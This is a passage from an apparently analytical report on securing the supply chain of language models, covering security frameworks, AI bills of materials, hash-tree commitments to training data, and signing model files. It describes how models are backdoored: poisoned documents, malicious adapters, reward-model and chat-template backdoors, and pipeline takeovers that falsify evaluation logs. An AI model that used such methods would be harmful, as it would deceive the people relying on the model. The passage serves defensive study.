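OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* is the entry closest to the hospital's problem. It describes several kinds of model tampering that an IT department might overlook. One involves adapters, small sets of extra weights that users attach to an existing model to specialise it. The hospital could verify the base model carefully and then load a malicious adapter on top of it. People also merge models by combining their weights, and OWASP warns that attackers can use merging to get around reviews. Shared services that convert models between file formats are another weak point. The security company HiddenLayer published an attack on one such service that could put malicious code into public models.

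Attackers can also replace a model after deployment by taking apart a mobile app and repackaging it with an altered model. OWASP cites an attack of this type that affected 116 apps on Google Play, some used for face authentication and financial services.

OWASP advises users to vet data sources and suppliers, recheck the suppliers periodically, and keep a signed, current inventory of components. Published models have weak provenance, meaning poor records of where they came from and who changed them, so OWASP also advises taking models only from verifiable sources and checking signatures and file hashes. Hashes only partly make up for the poor records, because they contain no information about what the supplier did before release. OWASP recommends adversarial testing too, but notes that an attacker can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks. A user who follows all this advice still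 depends on the supplier being honest and careful.

MITRE organizes ATLAS by attackers' tactics, roughly in the order an attack unfolds. Batzolis and colleagues call ATLAS's threat intelligence indispensable, but they consider this arrangement better suited to hunting for intruders than to assigning responsibilities at each step of development.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released its own draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Batzolis and colleagues had criticised NIST's 2025 taxonomy for treating everything before a model's release as a single training phase, which makes it impossible to distinguish an attack on data labelling from one on preference training.

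The new draft uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier drafts used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs US agencies to replace the term in official communications and non-statutory documents. The new term therefore doesn't mean that a framework covers only very advanced systems.

### Guides for the people who build models

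NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) extends the agency's general guide for software producers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI*, the NIST document covers all of model development, from finding data through training and evaluation to building the model into a larger system.

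Ordinary software security practices had to be extended for AI because they assume that code and data are separate. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* quotes NIST's remark that AI blurs the "traditional boundaries between system code and system data". A company can have a second engineer approve every change to its code, but it could not do the same for trillions of tokens of training data.

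Some of the guide's tasks would give outsiders something to examine. P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI version 1.1 (SSDF-AI)* maps the tasks to those of another supply-chain framework. It matches PS.2.1 to protecting the integrity of a release, PS.3.2 to delivering provenance and a list of components, and PO.3.3 to producing attestations, which are formal statements about how the producer works. All three help a customer who already trusts the producer to describe its work honestly.

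Google's SAIF centers on 15 risks and links each to the parts of an AI system it affects. It also separates the creators of models from their consumers. The hospital is a consumer. The firm that fine-tuned the hospital's model on medical text was both, since it started with somebody else's weights and released new ones, so it would need to follow the advice for both.

### Profiles and standards for whole organisations

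NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing computer security risks. It lists desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST calls a version adapted to a shared interest a "community profile", and has made profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, do the same for AI. Their draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Tampering falls mainly under the first. For each outcome in the framework, the draft proposes a priority from 1 (highest) to 3 and adds any AI-specific considerations.

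Megas and colleagues suggest sorting network traffic by whether people, automated processes, AI tools or outsiders generated it. They think tracking traffic is especially useful around model registries and dataset sources, where it could reveal an attempted supply-chain attack. They also warn that organisations may struggle to list all the AI they use, because suppliers increasingly build it into existing products.

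The draft's only advice on making supply-chain security part of risk management, and on monitoring how well it works over a product's life, is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." This outcome gets priority 3 in all three areas. NIST may be right that the general methods carry over, but a security manager who knows how to vet a software vendor won't learn from that sentence what is different about a vendor of model weights.

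The profile has made little progress since December 2025. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish an initial public draft during the year. NIST (2026) circulated a paper before a working session on 28 April to gather views for that draft, and held two more sessions in May. In mid-November, the renamed project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile is still preliminary, and its priorities could change.

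More than 6,500 people contributed to the draft through NIST's community of interest, but SiliconANGLE (2025) found that security professionals had mixed reactions. One complaint was that the draft has no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the draft as nonbinding but says regulators and plaintiffs might come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a company could have to explain in court why it didn't follow the draft.

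ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how organisations manage AI. Batzolis and colleagues list its requirements, which include risk and impact assessments, controls on data resources, and oversight of suppliers. Unlike NIST's guidance, it offers certification. A certificate shows a buyer that an auditor examined how a company manages its AI, but not that any particular weight file is clean.

ETSI EN 304 223 has 13 principles across five phases of a system's life, and is one of the few frameworks to include retirement. Batzolis and colleagues credit ETSI with considering confidentiality, integrity and availability, but describe the framework as high-level policy guidance that doesn't break the phases into separate steps.

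### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to a system's risk and each company's role. Article 15, which deals most directly with tampering, requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity in high-risk systems and lists poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components among the attacks to guard against. Other articles require data governance, logging and human oversight. Batzolis and colleagues put the fines at up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

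Most of that does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products, have applied since August 2025. These providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risks, its provider must also carry out adversarial testing and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The word "adequate" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, so a developer could comply with excellent defences against outsiders but much weaker checks on its own engineers.

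Regulators can also use their existing powers to oversee deployers. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has given bank examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, with separate parts on data governance, outside vendors, cybersecurity and documentation. A bank that downloads a model can therefore expect an examiner to ask about the supplier, while a hospital that does the same may not face such questions.

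### Where the training data came from

Several of these frameworks cover the origin of training data. OWASP tells users to vet their data sources and use only trusted suppliers. Megas and colleagues assign priority 1 to data inventories and advise organisations to maintain the provenance of their datasets. They add that developers may also need to record changes made to data in memory during training, which leave no file. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, lists data governance and provenance as a concern in design, development, deployment and operation. The EU requires a public summary of training data.

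These instructions all point towards keeping a record of sources, but they differ on who can see it. Under the Cyber AI Profile, an organisation could keep the record to itself. Under the delivery task in SP 800-218A, the customer would receive one. The EU summary is open to everyone, but a summary of several trillion tokens can't list every page, so a poisoned page is unlikely to appear in it.

The Cyber AI Profile tells organisations to "Maintain provenance of AI datasets", but it is vague about what the record is for and doesn't specify its minimum contents or who should check them. A law-firm summary on Mondaq interprets the draft as asking organisations to verify the provenance and integrity of training data as rigorously as they do for software and hardware. Taken literally, this is impossible for most of the text used to train a large model. A company can check the publisher's signature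 on a software package, but a web page collected by a crawler rarely has one.

The draft explains that modified data could be a sign of poisoning. That is true if someone alters a dataset after the developer has collected it, but an outsider who posts poisoned text for crawlers to find doesn't need to modify anything later. The provenance record will correctly show that the text came from that website on that date. This won't reveal the poisoning in advance, but an investigator who later learns that the website was malicious can use the record to find out which models trained on it.

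The records can also be attacked. Batzolis and colleagues note that someone could falsify provenance to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records might reveal sensitive information about a company's systems. They also point to the handoff of records from the data team to the team that trains the model. Nobody outside the company checks at that stage that the records are complete, and later testing can't fully repair the damage if they aren't.

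### Protecting weights from thieves

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, which are mostly state agencies, and level 5 covers those institutions' top-priority operations.

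Some defences against theft, such as tight control of accounts and careful vetting of staff, also make tampering harder. Limiting how much data leaves a developer's network can slow a thief down a great deal, because a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. But a saboteur only needs to change something, and may have very little data to move. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would take up only a couple of megabytes, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop them because they would enter the network with the legitimate training data.

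Encryption has a similar gap. It stops a thief from reading stolen files, but an engineer authorised to work on the weights can still alter them before they are encrypted. If the original developer has released the weights openly, theft no longer matters, so the hospital gains nothing from learning how well the developer could have kept them secret.

RAND's lifecycle guide puts confidentiality and secure storage in one family of controls, and verification, signing and version control in another, called model and artifact integrity. Both families apply in all four phases of the lifecycle. A developer that advertises a high security level should therefore still have to explain who could have changed the weights and what would have revealed the change.

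### A lifecycle divided by who could attack it

While engineers usually divide a model's life by the order of their work, Batzolis and colleagues divide it by how the model could be attacked. For each activity, they consider which attackers have access, which artifacts are exposed, and how an attacker would reach them. They start a new stage when one of these changes enough to raise different security concerns. They describe this as a guiding heuristic, not a formal procedure.

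The frameworks identify four classes of attacker: outsiders, insiders, end users and supply-chain intermediaries. The intermediaries are the people who run model hubs or maintain software libraries. They hold the model or its components on the way from developer to user and could change either, but Zingg and colleagues did not give them a separate category in their list of adversaries.

The result is 32 stages in four layers, with six stages for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and 12 for the running application. Batzolis and colleagues say that earlier frameworks did not treat 13 of the 32 as separate stages.

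The worked example is the boundary between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which some other frameworks merge. The two involve different people and expose different artifacts. Preference training relies on rankings of answers and on the reward model, an automatic judge trained on those rankings, and whoever trains the reward model could put a backdoor in it. A security team that treats the two as one stage might read every fine-tuning example and consider the stage checked, even though those examples would show no trace of a corrupted ranking or a compromised reward model.

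Updates and retirement are separate stages. When a publisher withdraws a model, someone else may be able to claim its name on a hub, and uncancelled access keys may still work.

Batzolis and colleagues place 12 operational functions alongside the stages, such as running the automated pipeline and tracking experiments. They describe how an attacker who took over the pipeline could insert a poisoned model, edit the experiment records so that the model appeared to have passed its evaluation, disable its output filters and silence the alerts. This matters to anyone who relies on a developer's logs as evidence, because the compromised system may also have written those logs.

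Nine governance categories bring the scheme to 53 units, which is a lot for any organisation to manage. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adopting it gradually, starting with the four layers and the points where one team hands over to the next. A small company that stopped there would miss the distinction between fine-tuning and preference training, which is the kind of detail that justifies the scheme.

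### Rules about decisions, and rules about evidence

Batzolis and colleagues also mapped provisions from the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's broader, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to stages of this lifecycle. They labelled each provision by whether it shapes decisions, such as which data to select, or produces evidence, such as documents, logs and reports.

The researchers counted 33 provisions that applied to a specific part of the lifecycle. Eleven belonged to the data and model layers, and ten of those shaped decisions. The other 22 applied from the model's release onwards, and all of them produced evidence. The researchers conclude that evidence is concentrated around deployment, where regulators can see the system, even though developers make the most consequential choices earlier, when regulators see least. A company could satisfy every later requirement even if nobody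 had verified the earlier decisions that determined whether its model was safe.

Under the Act, the deployer becomes responsible for human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with AI, but it typically can't see how the developer chose the data or trained the model. The hospital could therefore keep complete logs and still not know that its model has a backdoor.

The count is less reliable than it looks. Choosing data and setting an alignment strategy happen during development by definition, so the labels account for much of the pattern. The count also has a small inconsistency, because Batzolis and colleagues describe the Act's duties on general-purpose models as evidence-producing, but two of those duties are among the 11 early provisions. That would leave at most nine that shape decisions. The table they counted from omits Article 15, the Act's main cybersecurity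 article for high-risk systems, and uses none of the detailed tasks in SP 800-218A, which begin with data sourcing.

The paper synthesizes existing literature and rules and includes no measurements of its own. Its authors say that other analysts might place some provisions differently, that the incidents they map onto their stages are illustrations, and that a companion study will test the structure. They expect the main pattern to hold, and it probably will, because moving a few provisions would not let an outsider observe the training run. The Act does require documents about development, but the developer writes them, and a malicious developer could falsify them.

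### Adoption and results

Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, gives a commercial reason to adopt a framework. She writes that customers, investors and regulators tend to view organisations that align with such guidance as more secure, resilient and responsible. A company could earn that reputation without becoming any harder to attack, so it would still want to know whether adopting a framework prevents incidents.

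RAND ranks controls by how much risk they might remove. It weighted threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, then added up how much each control could help. The ranking is useful to a team that can't do everything at once, particularly since 11 of the guide's 15 families of controls appear in every phase. But it is based on a calculation, not on what happened to organisations that used the controls. RAND calls it a starting point and says an organisation's own risks may differ.

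Some evidence suggests that people often don't follow individual recommendations. OWASP advises checking signatures, but publishers on Hugging Face rarely use the hub's signing option. OWASP also advises keeping an inventory of components, yet most respondents to Plexal and Oxford's small survey lacked a full view of their own supply chain. The signing figures come from an open hub and may not reflect practice inside the largest developers, which have more staff and more to lose.

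Measuring the effect on incidents would be harder. A researcher could compare companies that follow a framework with companies that don't, but the two groups probably differ in size, budget and attractiveness to attackers. The comparison might still work for malicious packages and stolen passwords, because companies notice and can count many of those attacks. For altered weights, it could easily give the wrong answer, because good logging and monitoring make a company more likely to discover tampering. The companies that follow the advice best might therefore report the most incidents.

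## Records of data, training and components

Suppose the hospital has used its model for a year when a researcher reports that someone poisoned a public collection of medical questions and answers. The hospital needs to know whether its model was trained on that collection. Nobody can tell from the weights, and the engineers who did the fine-tuning may have forgotten the details or changed jobs. The hospital has to rely on whatever the developers wrote down at the time.

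### What an investigator would need

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six claims a developer should record about a training run. Each would help an investigator trace a different kind of tampering.

| Claim | What the developer records | Tampering it could help to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Names, versions and hashes of the datasets, and the rules for sampling from them | A poisoned dataset, or a sampling rule that someone changed to favour a poisoned source |
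| Code lineage | Training scripts, settings and the exact saved version of each | An unapproved edit, such as a line that loads extra examples |
| Environment | Exact versions of software packages and a hash of the system image | A malicious package that altered data or weights during the run |
| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds | Random numbers that someone replaced in order to hide a backdoor |
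| Compute context | Type of processor, and versions of its drivers and compilers | A compromised driver or compiler |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs and hashes of the output files | Weights that someone swapped or retrained after the run |

An investigator can use these records to narrow the search. If the file on the model hub doesn't match the output hash in the run metadata, someone changed the weights after training, and the investigator should start with that change. If the hashes match, the investigator might next compare the recorded training script with the version that reviewers approved.

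Most of the entries are names and hashes, so the developer also has to keep what they refer to. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a surviving copy of a dataset is the right one, but not to recover a deleted dataset. Keeping the data is affordable. At about four bytes per token, Olmo 3's training mix would take up some 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

None of the six claims explicitly covers the weights that a fine-tuning run started from, although a developer could add a hash of them to the settings. This gap matters for the hospital because, without the hash, the record of the medical fine-tune would omit the most influential input.

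Tan and colleagues say that developers rarely tie such claims cryptographically to the files they describe. They propose putting the claims in signed attestations that contain the model's hash, so that nobody can pass off a clean model's record as that of a different file. Their four-page paper sets out a design and a test plan but has no results yet.

### Bills of materials

Software companies already keep similar records. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a program, the components of those components, and so on. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 other government bodies, calls it a "nested inventory". When someone finds a flaw in a component, companies can search their SBOMs for that component. CISA says they should also be able to conclude that they are unaffected if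 it isn't listed, which is only safe if the list is complete. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM for products with digital elements.

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) may omit the most important parts of a language model, because CISA doesn't require it to list files that aren't code. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system.

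According to CISA, SPDX and CycloneDX are the two widely used formats for bills of materials. Both are international standards that software can read and search. CycloneDX comes from OWASP and has a machine-learning version, the ML-BOM, which Tan and colleagues chose for the claims a developer makes at release. They also cite a guide to writing bills of materials for AI models and datasets in SPDX 3.0.

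A format determines how to write an entry, but people still have to agree on which entries to include. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, a voluntary list of 50 elements in seven clusters. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries, including CISA, wrote it with the European Commission.

| Cluster | Elements |
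|---|---|
| Metadata, about the record itself | Author; record version; data format name; data format version; author signature; tool name; tool version; generation context; timestamp; dependency relationship |
| System-level properties | Name; components; producer; version; timestamp; data flow; data usage; input/output properties; intended application area |
| Models | Name; identifier; version; timestamp; producer; description; hash value; hash algorithm; properties; input-output properties; training properties; licence; external references |
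| Datasets | Name; description; content; identifier; hash; provenance; statistical properties; sensitivity; dependency relationship; licence |
| Infrastructure | Software; hardware |
| Security properties | Controls; compliance; policy information; references to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Security metrics; operational performance |

The model entries for the hospital's file would include its hash and describe it as a compressed copy of a medical fine-tune of the original model. CISA's general guidance allows only one producer per component, but the G7 list allows several, so the record could name all three developers. The hospital could then search the dataset entries for the poisoned collection. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists this kind of faster response to vulnerabilities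 and breaches as a benefit.

### Inventory and provenance

An inventory lists a model's components, while a provenance record also describes how developers used them to build the model. Two developers who start with the same base weights, dataset and software could write identical inventories. If one of them changed the sampling rule so that 250 poisoned documents each appeared a hundred times in training, the two models could behave very differently even though their inventories matched.

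The G7 list is mostly an inventory, with some provenance. The dataset provenance element covers sources, collection methods, processing and labelling. The model description covers the earlier models that a developer fine-tuned or imitated. But the training properties can be just a link to documentation such as a model card, which the publisher can edit at any time. None of the 50 elements is specifically for training scripts, hardware or logs, all of which Tan and colleagues would record. A developer who wants to support a later investigation needs both kinds of record.

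It also matters who wrote the record and when. The G7 list names the record's author separately from the model's producer because they may be different organisations. The generation context element shows whether the record was made before, during or after the build. If the hospital's IT department ran a tool on the downloaded file, the department would get the correct hash but would have to copy the training history from the hub page.

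The G7 group says that an AI-BOM doesn't protect a supply chain on its own, and that organisations need to connect it to security advisories and to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those connections work well for software libraries, because researchers regularly find and publish their flaws. Advisories about poisoned datasets or backdoored weights will probably be much rarer, since nobody can reliably find the backdoors.

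### Committing to a dataset without publishing it

Many developers have legal or commercial reasons to keep their training data private. They can still commit to it by publishing a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. The dataset hash in the G7 list is the simplest kind of commitment. But a developer that has hashed the whole dataset as one file can't prove that it contains a particular document without handing over the rest.

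A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this problem. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root. For four documents d₁ to d₄, with H as the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the tree is:

h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

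root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Suppose the developer has published the root and wants to prove to an auditor that d₃ is in the dataset. The developer sends d₃, h₄ and h₁₂, but not the other three documents. The auditor hashes d₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks that the result equals the root.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. *PrivaDE* (2025), which uses hash trees in a marketplace for data, gives the number of levels as log₂(n) for n documents, rounded up. A dataset of 2³⁰ documents, about a billion, needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 960 bytes, and another 30 bits show whether each one goes on the left or the right. If the dataset doubles, the proof grows by only about 32 bytes. To fake a proof, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

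*PrivaDE* puts a label in front of each input, either "document" or "pair of hashes", so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as a document. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each example together with its source, its licence and a digest of how the developer processed it, so a change to any of these also changes the root.

The hashes in a proof can leak a little information. Someone who suspects that a neighbouring document is a particular patient's letter could hash the letter and check for a match. *Trust but Verify* (2021) describes a tree that prevents this by using a secret random value for each item, which the developer reveals only when opening that item.

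A commitment is most useful if the developer can't quietly replace it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes publishing the root in an append-only log, a public list that people can add to but not edit. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match the published one. This would expose any change made to the dataset as it passed from the data team to the training team.

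### Proving that a document is absent

The hospital would rather hear that the poisoned examples were not in the training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues say cryptography can prove this too. One way is to use a sorted hash tree, which the developer builds after sorting the document hashes from smallest to largest.

Suppose a dataset has four documents whose hashes are 12, 31, 58 and 90, and the hospital asks about an example whose hash is 47. The developer proves that 31 and 58 are in the tree, and the auditor can tell from the left and right turns in the two proofs that they are neighbours. Because the tree is sorted, 47 could only be between them, so it isn't in the tree. With a billion documents, the two inclusion proofs take at most 1,920 bytes, plus 64 bytes for the two neighbouring hashes.

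The proof only works if the developer sorted the tree correctly. A dishonest developer could put 47 after 90 and "prove" its absence by showing 31 and 58. An auditor therefore has to check the order of the entire list once. For a billion documents, that means reading about 34 gigabytes of hashes, which an ordinary computer can do, and the auditor doesn't need the documents themselves. Alternatively, the developer can use a tree in which each hash has only one possible position, so that an empty position proves absence.

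Absence proofs are also hard to combine with the secret random values that protect neighbouring documents. If the developer mixes a different secret value into each hash, the auditor can't work out where a missing document's hash would have been.

Hashes only match exact copies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that minor changes in wording give a completely different hash, even if the meaning is identical. A developer could truthfully prove that a poisoned example is absent from a dataset that contains the same example with one extra comma. Ordinary cleaning can also prevent a match. If the developer stripped the menus from a web page before training, the hash of the original page won't match anything in the tree.

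The auditor and the developer also have to agree on what counts as a document. If the tree has one hash per web page, nobody can use it to search for a poisoned paragraph that an attacker pasted into many pages. One hash per paragraph would allow this search, but the tree would be much larger, and an attacker could still evade the search by rewording the paragraph each time.

Even perfect proofs of inclusion and absence cover only the dataset behind the root. A developer could commit to a clean dataset, add 250 poisoned documents, train on the result, and then give valid proofs that the clean dataset doesn't contain them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that current methods can't efficiently bind attestations about training data to the resulting model. Closing this gap requires evidence from the training run itself, which Liu and Sharma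 (2026) try to provide in *Training Witnesses*.

### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, because of storage costs or legal risk. Two people who download from the same list a year apart may end up with different datasets. Zingg and colleagues consider such a list a weaker form of release because the content can change or disappear. They cite the removal of the books portion of RedPajama, a public training dataset, and a licence change for a collection of Finnish news.

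This lets a poisoner hide the evidence. Someone who controls a website can post poisoned text, wait for the crawler to collect it, and then restore the original page, so an investigator who later follows the address will find nothing wrong. An attacker can also poison a page after the original developer has used it, which affects anyone who later builds a dataset from the same list of addresses.

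If the developer publishes a hash next to each address, users can discard pages that have changed, but the hash doesn't give an investigator the original text. A mismatch is also weak evidence of an attack, because web pages change constantly for harmless reasons such as new adverts and corrected typos. An investigator can find out what the model learned from only if someone kept a copy. The copy doesn't need to be public, and the developer could show an auditor the saved page together with its inclusion proof.

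### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. Even if they publish all of it and the prompts that produced it, outsiders may learn nothing about the other model's training data. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) cites research on "subliminal learning", in which a model trained to imitate another picks up some of its preferences or behaviour. A poisoned model might therefore pass on something that nobody could spot by reading its output.

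Hong and colleagues traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand, using the developers' technical reports and the documentation of everything those reports mentioned. They recorded 1,161 datasets, models, websites and other artifacts and 2,778 links between them, with some artifacts up to nine steps from the finished model. A second researcher checked 285 of the labels and agreed with nearly all.

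Olmo 3 had the largest map, with 681 artifacts, including 270 datasets and 163 other models. GPT-4's map had only 38 artifacts because OpenAI disclosed much less, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-4 was simpler to build. Even Olmo 3's map includes closed models and unnamed sources, and for six artifacts the researchers couldn't find any documentation or it no longer existed.

The Olmo 3 team decided not to use data taken directly from Meta's Llama models because of their licence. But Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, and some of these come from the Big-Math dataset, whose makers had used Llama 3.1 to rewrite them. This raised only a question about licences, but if Llama 3.1 had had a backdoor, it would have been just as hard to notice that its output had reached Olmo 3.

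Developers can also collect synthetic text without knowing it. Hong and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude 4 repeating false information that Claude 3 had made up. The company had accidentally collected Claude 3's output from the web. A truthful data record would have listed these pages as web text, because the developer believed they were.

Models can shape a dataset without writing any of it, because developers use them to label examples and to decide which pages are good enough to keep. If someone tampered with a filtering model so that it let certain poisoned pages through, the pages would have human authors and ordinary web addresses, and only a record of the filter would point to the cause. Hong and colleagues include labelling and filtering among the 13 kinds of link on their maps.

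Online services are especially hard to document. A company can change the model behind a service without renaming the service, so a record of which service a developer used to generate data may not identify the model's weights. The date of use helps only if the service's operator keeps its own records and is willing to share them.

The obvious remedy is to link each model's record to the records of the models it depends on. According to Hong and colleagues, the Linux Foundation's proposed AI-BOM covers only direct dependencies, so it would have missed Olmo 3's link to Llama. They end each of their maps at the next major model so that readers can continue with that model's map. Readers can't continue past a closed model whose developer publishes nothing. The maps also miss some links because Hong and colleagues used only one document per artifact and didn't look through code repositories.

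### Forged and missing entries

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes that people can delete, edit or regenerate unprotected logs after training without leaving evidence. Its system puts the log entries in a hash tree and publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. If someone later changes an entry, the new root won't match the published one.

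The system can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If an engineer loads poisoned examples and records a reputable dataset as their source, the tree will preserve the false entry. A signature would show who vouched for the entry, which might at least help identify the engineer.

An investigator can sometimes catch a false entry by comparing it with records that the forger doesn't control. The dataset's publisher can say whether the hash in the entry matches anything it released. A cloud provider's bills might show that a training run continued for six hours after its recorded end. Neither check would help much against a developer that made its own data and trained on its own computers.

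Omitting an entry from a record is easier than inventing a false one, and harder to detect. CISA asks authors to state whether they don't know the missing information or are withholding it. Readers can then ask about the gaps that honest authors declare, but a dishonest author will not mention the extra dataset, and the record will look complete.

Tan and colleagues don't assume that trustworthy records will be available. In their design, a gatekeeping system quarantines a model if its evidence is insufficient. This discourages missing records, but it would also give a forger a stronger reason to supply a convincing false one.

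### Records that help an attacker

An exact list of software versions shows attackers which known vulnerabilities they might exploit. A list of data sources shows someone poisoning the training data which websites to target, and the filtering code shows them how to word text so it passes the filters. A developer can fix a vulnerable package quickly but can't easily change where it gets trillions of tokens.

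Tan and colleagues would store the random seeds and the compute context as hashes. A hash hides a long random seed because nobody can guess the seed, but an attacker can identify a common processor or driver version by hashing all the common ones and seeing which matches. The developer can prevent this by mixing in a secret random value, as with the documents in *Trust but Verify*.

CISA accepts limits on who can see the record, as long as authorised parties can still get the data and use it in their security tools. It also says that the record's author should have a process for answering questions about security details it has removed, and that a recipient may treat the record as incomplete if essential information is missing. A developer could follow this approach by publishing the root of its dataset and the hash of its weights, and giving the detailed record only to customers and auditors,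 though this might exclude a hospital that downloaded a free file from a model hub.

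## Signing a model, and what a signature proves

Outsiders can use a developer's records only if they can tell who wrote them and which files they describe. Digital signatures are the usual way to establish both. A publisher signs data with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible.

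### From files to a signed manifest

If a publisher signed each file in a model's folder separately, someone could combine genuine files that don't belong together, such as this year's weights and last year's chat template. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format that avoids this by signing a list of all the files, called a manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which followed version 1.0 of the group's signing software by almost three months. The process has five steps:

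1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the folder, including the weights, tokenizer and configuration.
2. It lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a set of free signing services, the software also enters the signature in a public log.
5. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature.

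For files f₁ to fₙ, with H as the hash function, the publisher computes:

M = { (name₁, H(f₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fₙ)) }

σ = Sign(private key, M)

A user who has downloaded files g₁ to gₙ accepts them only if Verify(public key, M, σ) succeeds and H(gᵢ) = H(fᵢ) for every i. If an attacker alters a file, the hash check fails, and if they also edit the manifest M to match, the signature check fails.

A signature protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* found that signing the weights but not the templates and metadata wasn't enough to protect the model's behaviour. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would block the attack. Liu and Tsai cite two papers from 2026 on backdoors that sit entirely in the chat template.

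Checking also takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. For a 100-gigabyte model, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* reports a time of several minutes on an ordinary processor. Users may therefore check a model only when they download it, and miss later changes that an intruder or an employee makes to the copy on disk. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. Their own system hashes the model on the graphics processor as it loads, up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. The system still relies on the user's machine being secure.

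### Signing with an account instead of a key

Publishers have to store private keys safely, replace them after a theft and get the public keys to users. Sigstore removes most of this work by tying each signature to an account they already have.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how a publisher signs a model. The publisher's training system first proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public, append-only hash tree that can provide a short proof that it contains an entry. The publisher uploads this proof with the model. The log also records the time of the entry, so a user can confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the publisher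 signed.

The user has to tell the checking software which signer's identity to expect. If the hospital's IT staff copy that identity from the model's hub page, an impostor's model will pass, because the impostor wrote the page. They need to get it from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website or a contract.

Google recommends Sigstore partly because its public log is supposed to rule out split-view attacks, in which different users receive different models under the same name. The log can't do this alone. A malicious publisher could sign a clean model for most customers and a backdoored one for a hospital. Both signatures would be valid and both would appear in the log, but someone would have to notice the second entry and ask about it. Someone would also have to notice if a rogue employee signed a model in the company's name. Companies can also run Sigstore privately, in which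 case outsiders may not be able to read the log.

### What a valid signature establishes

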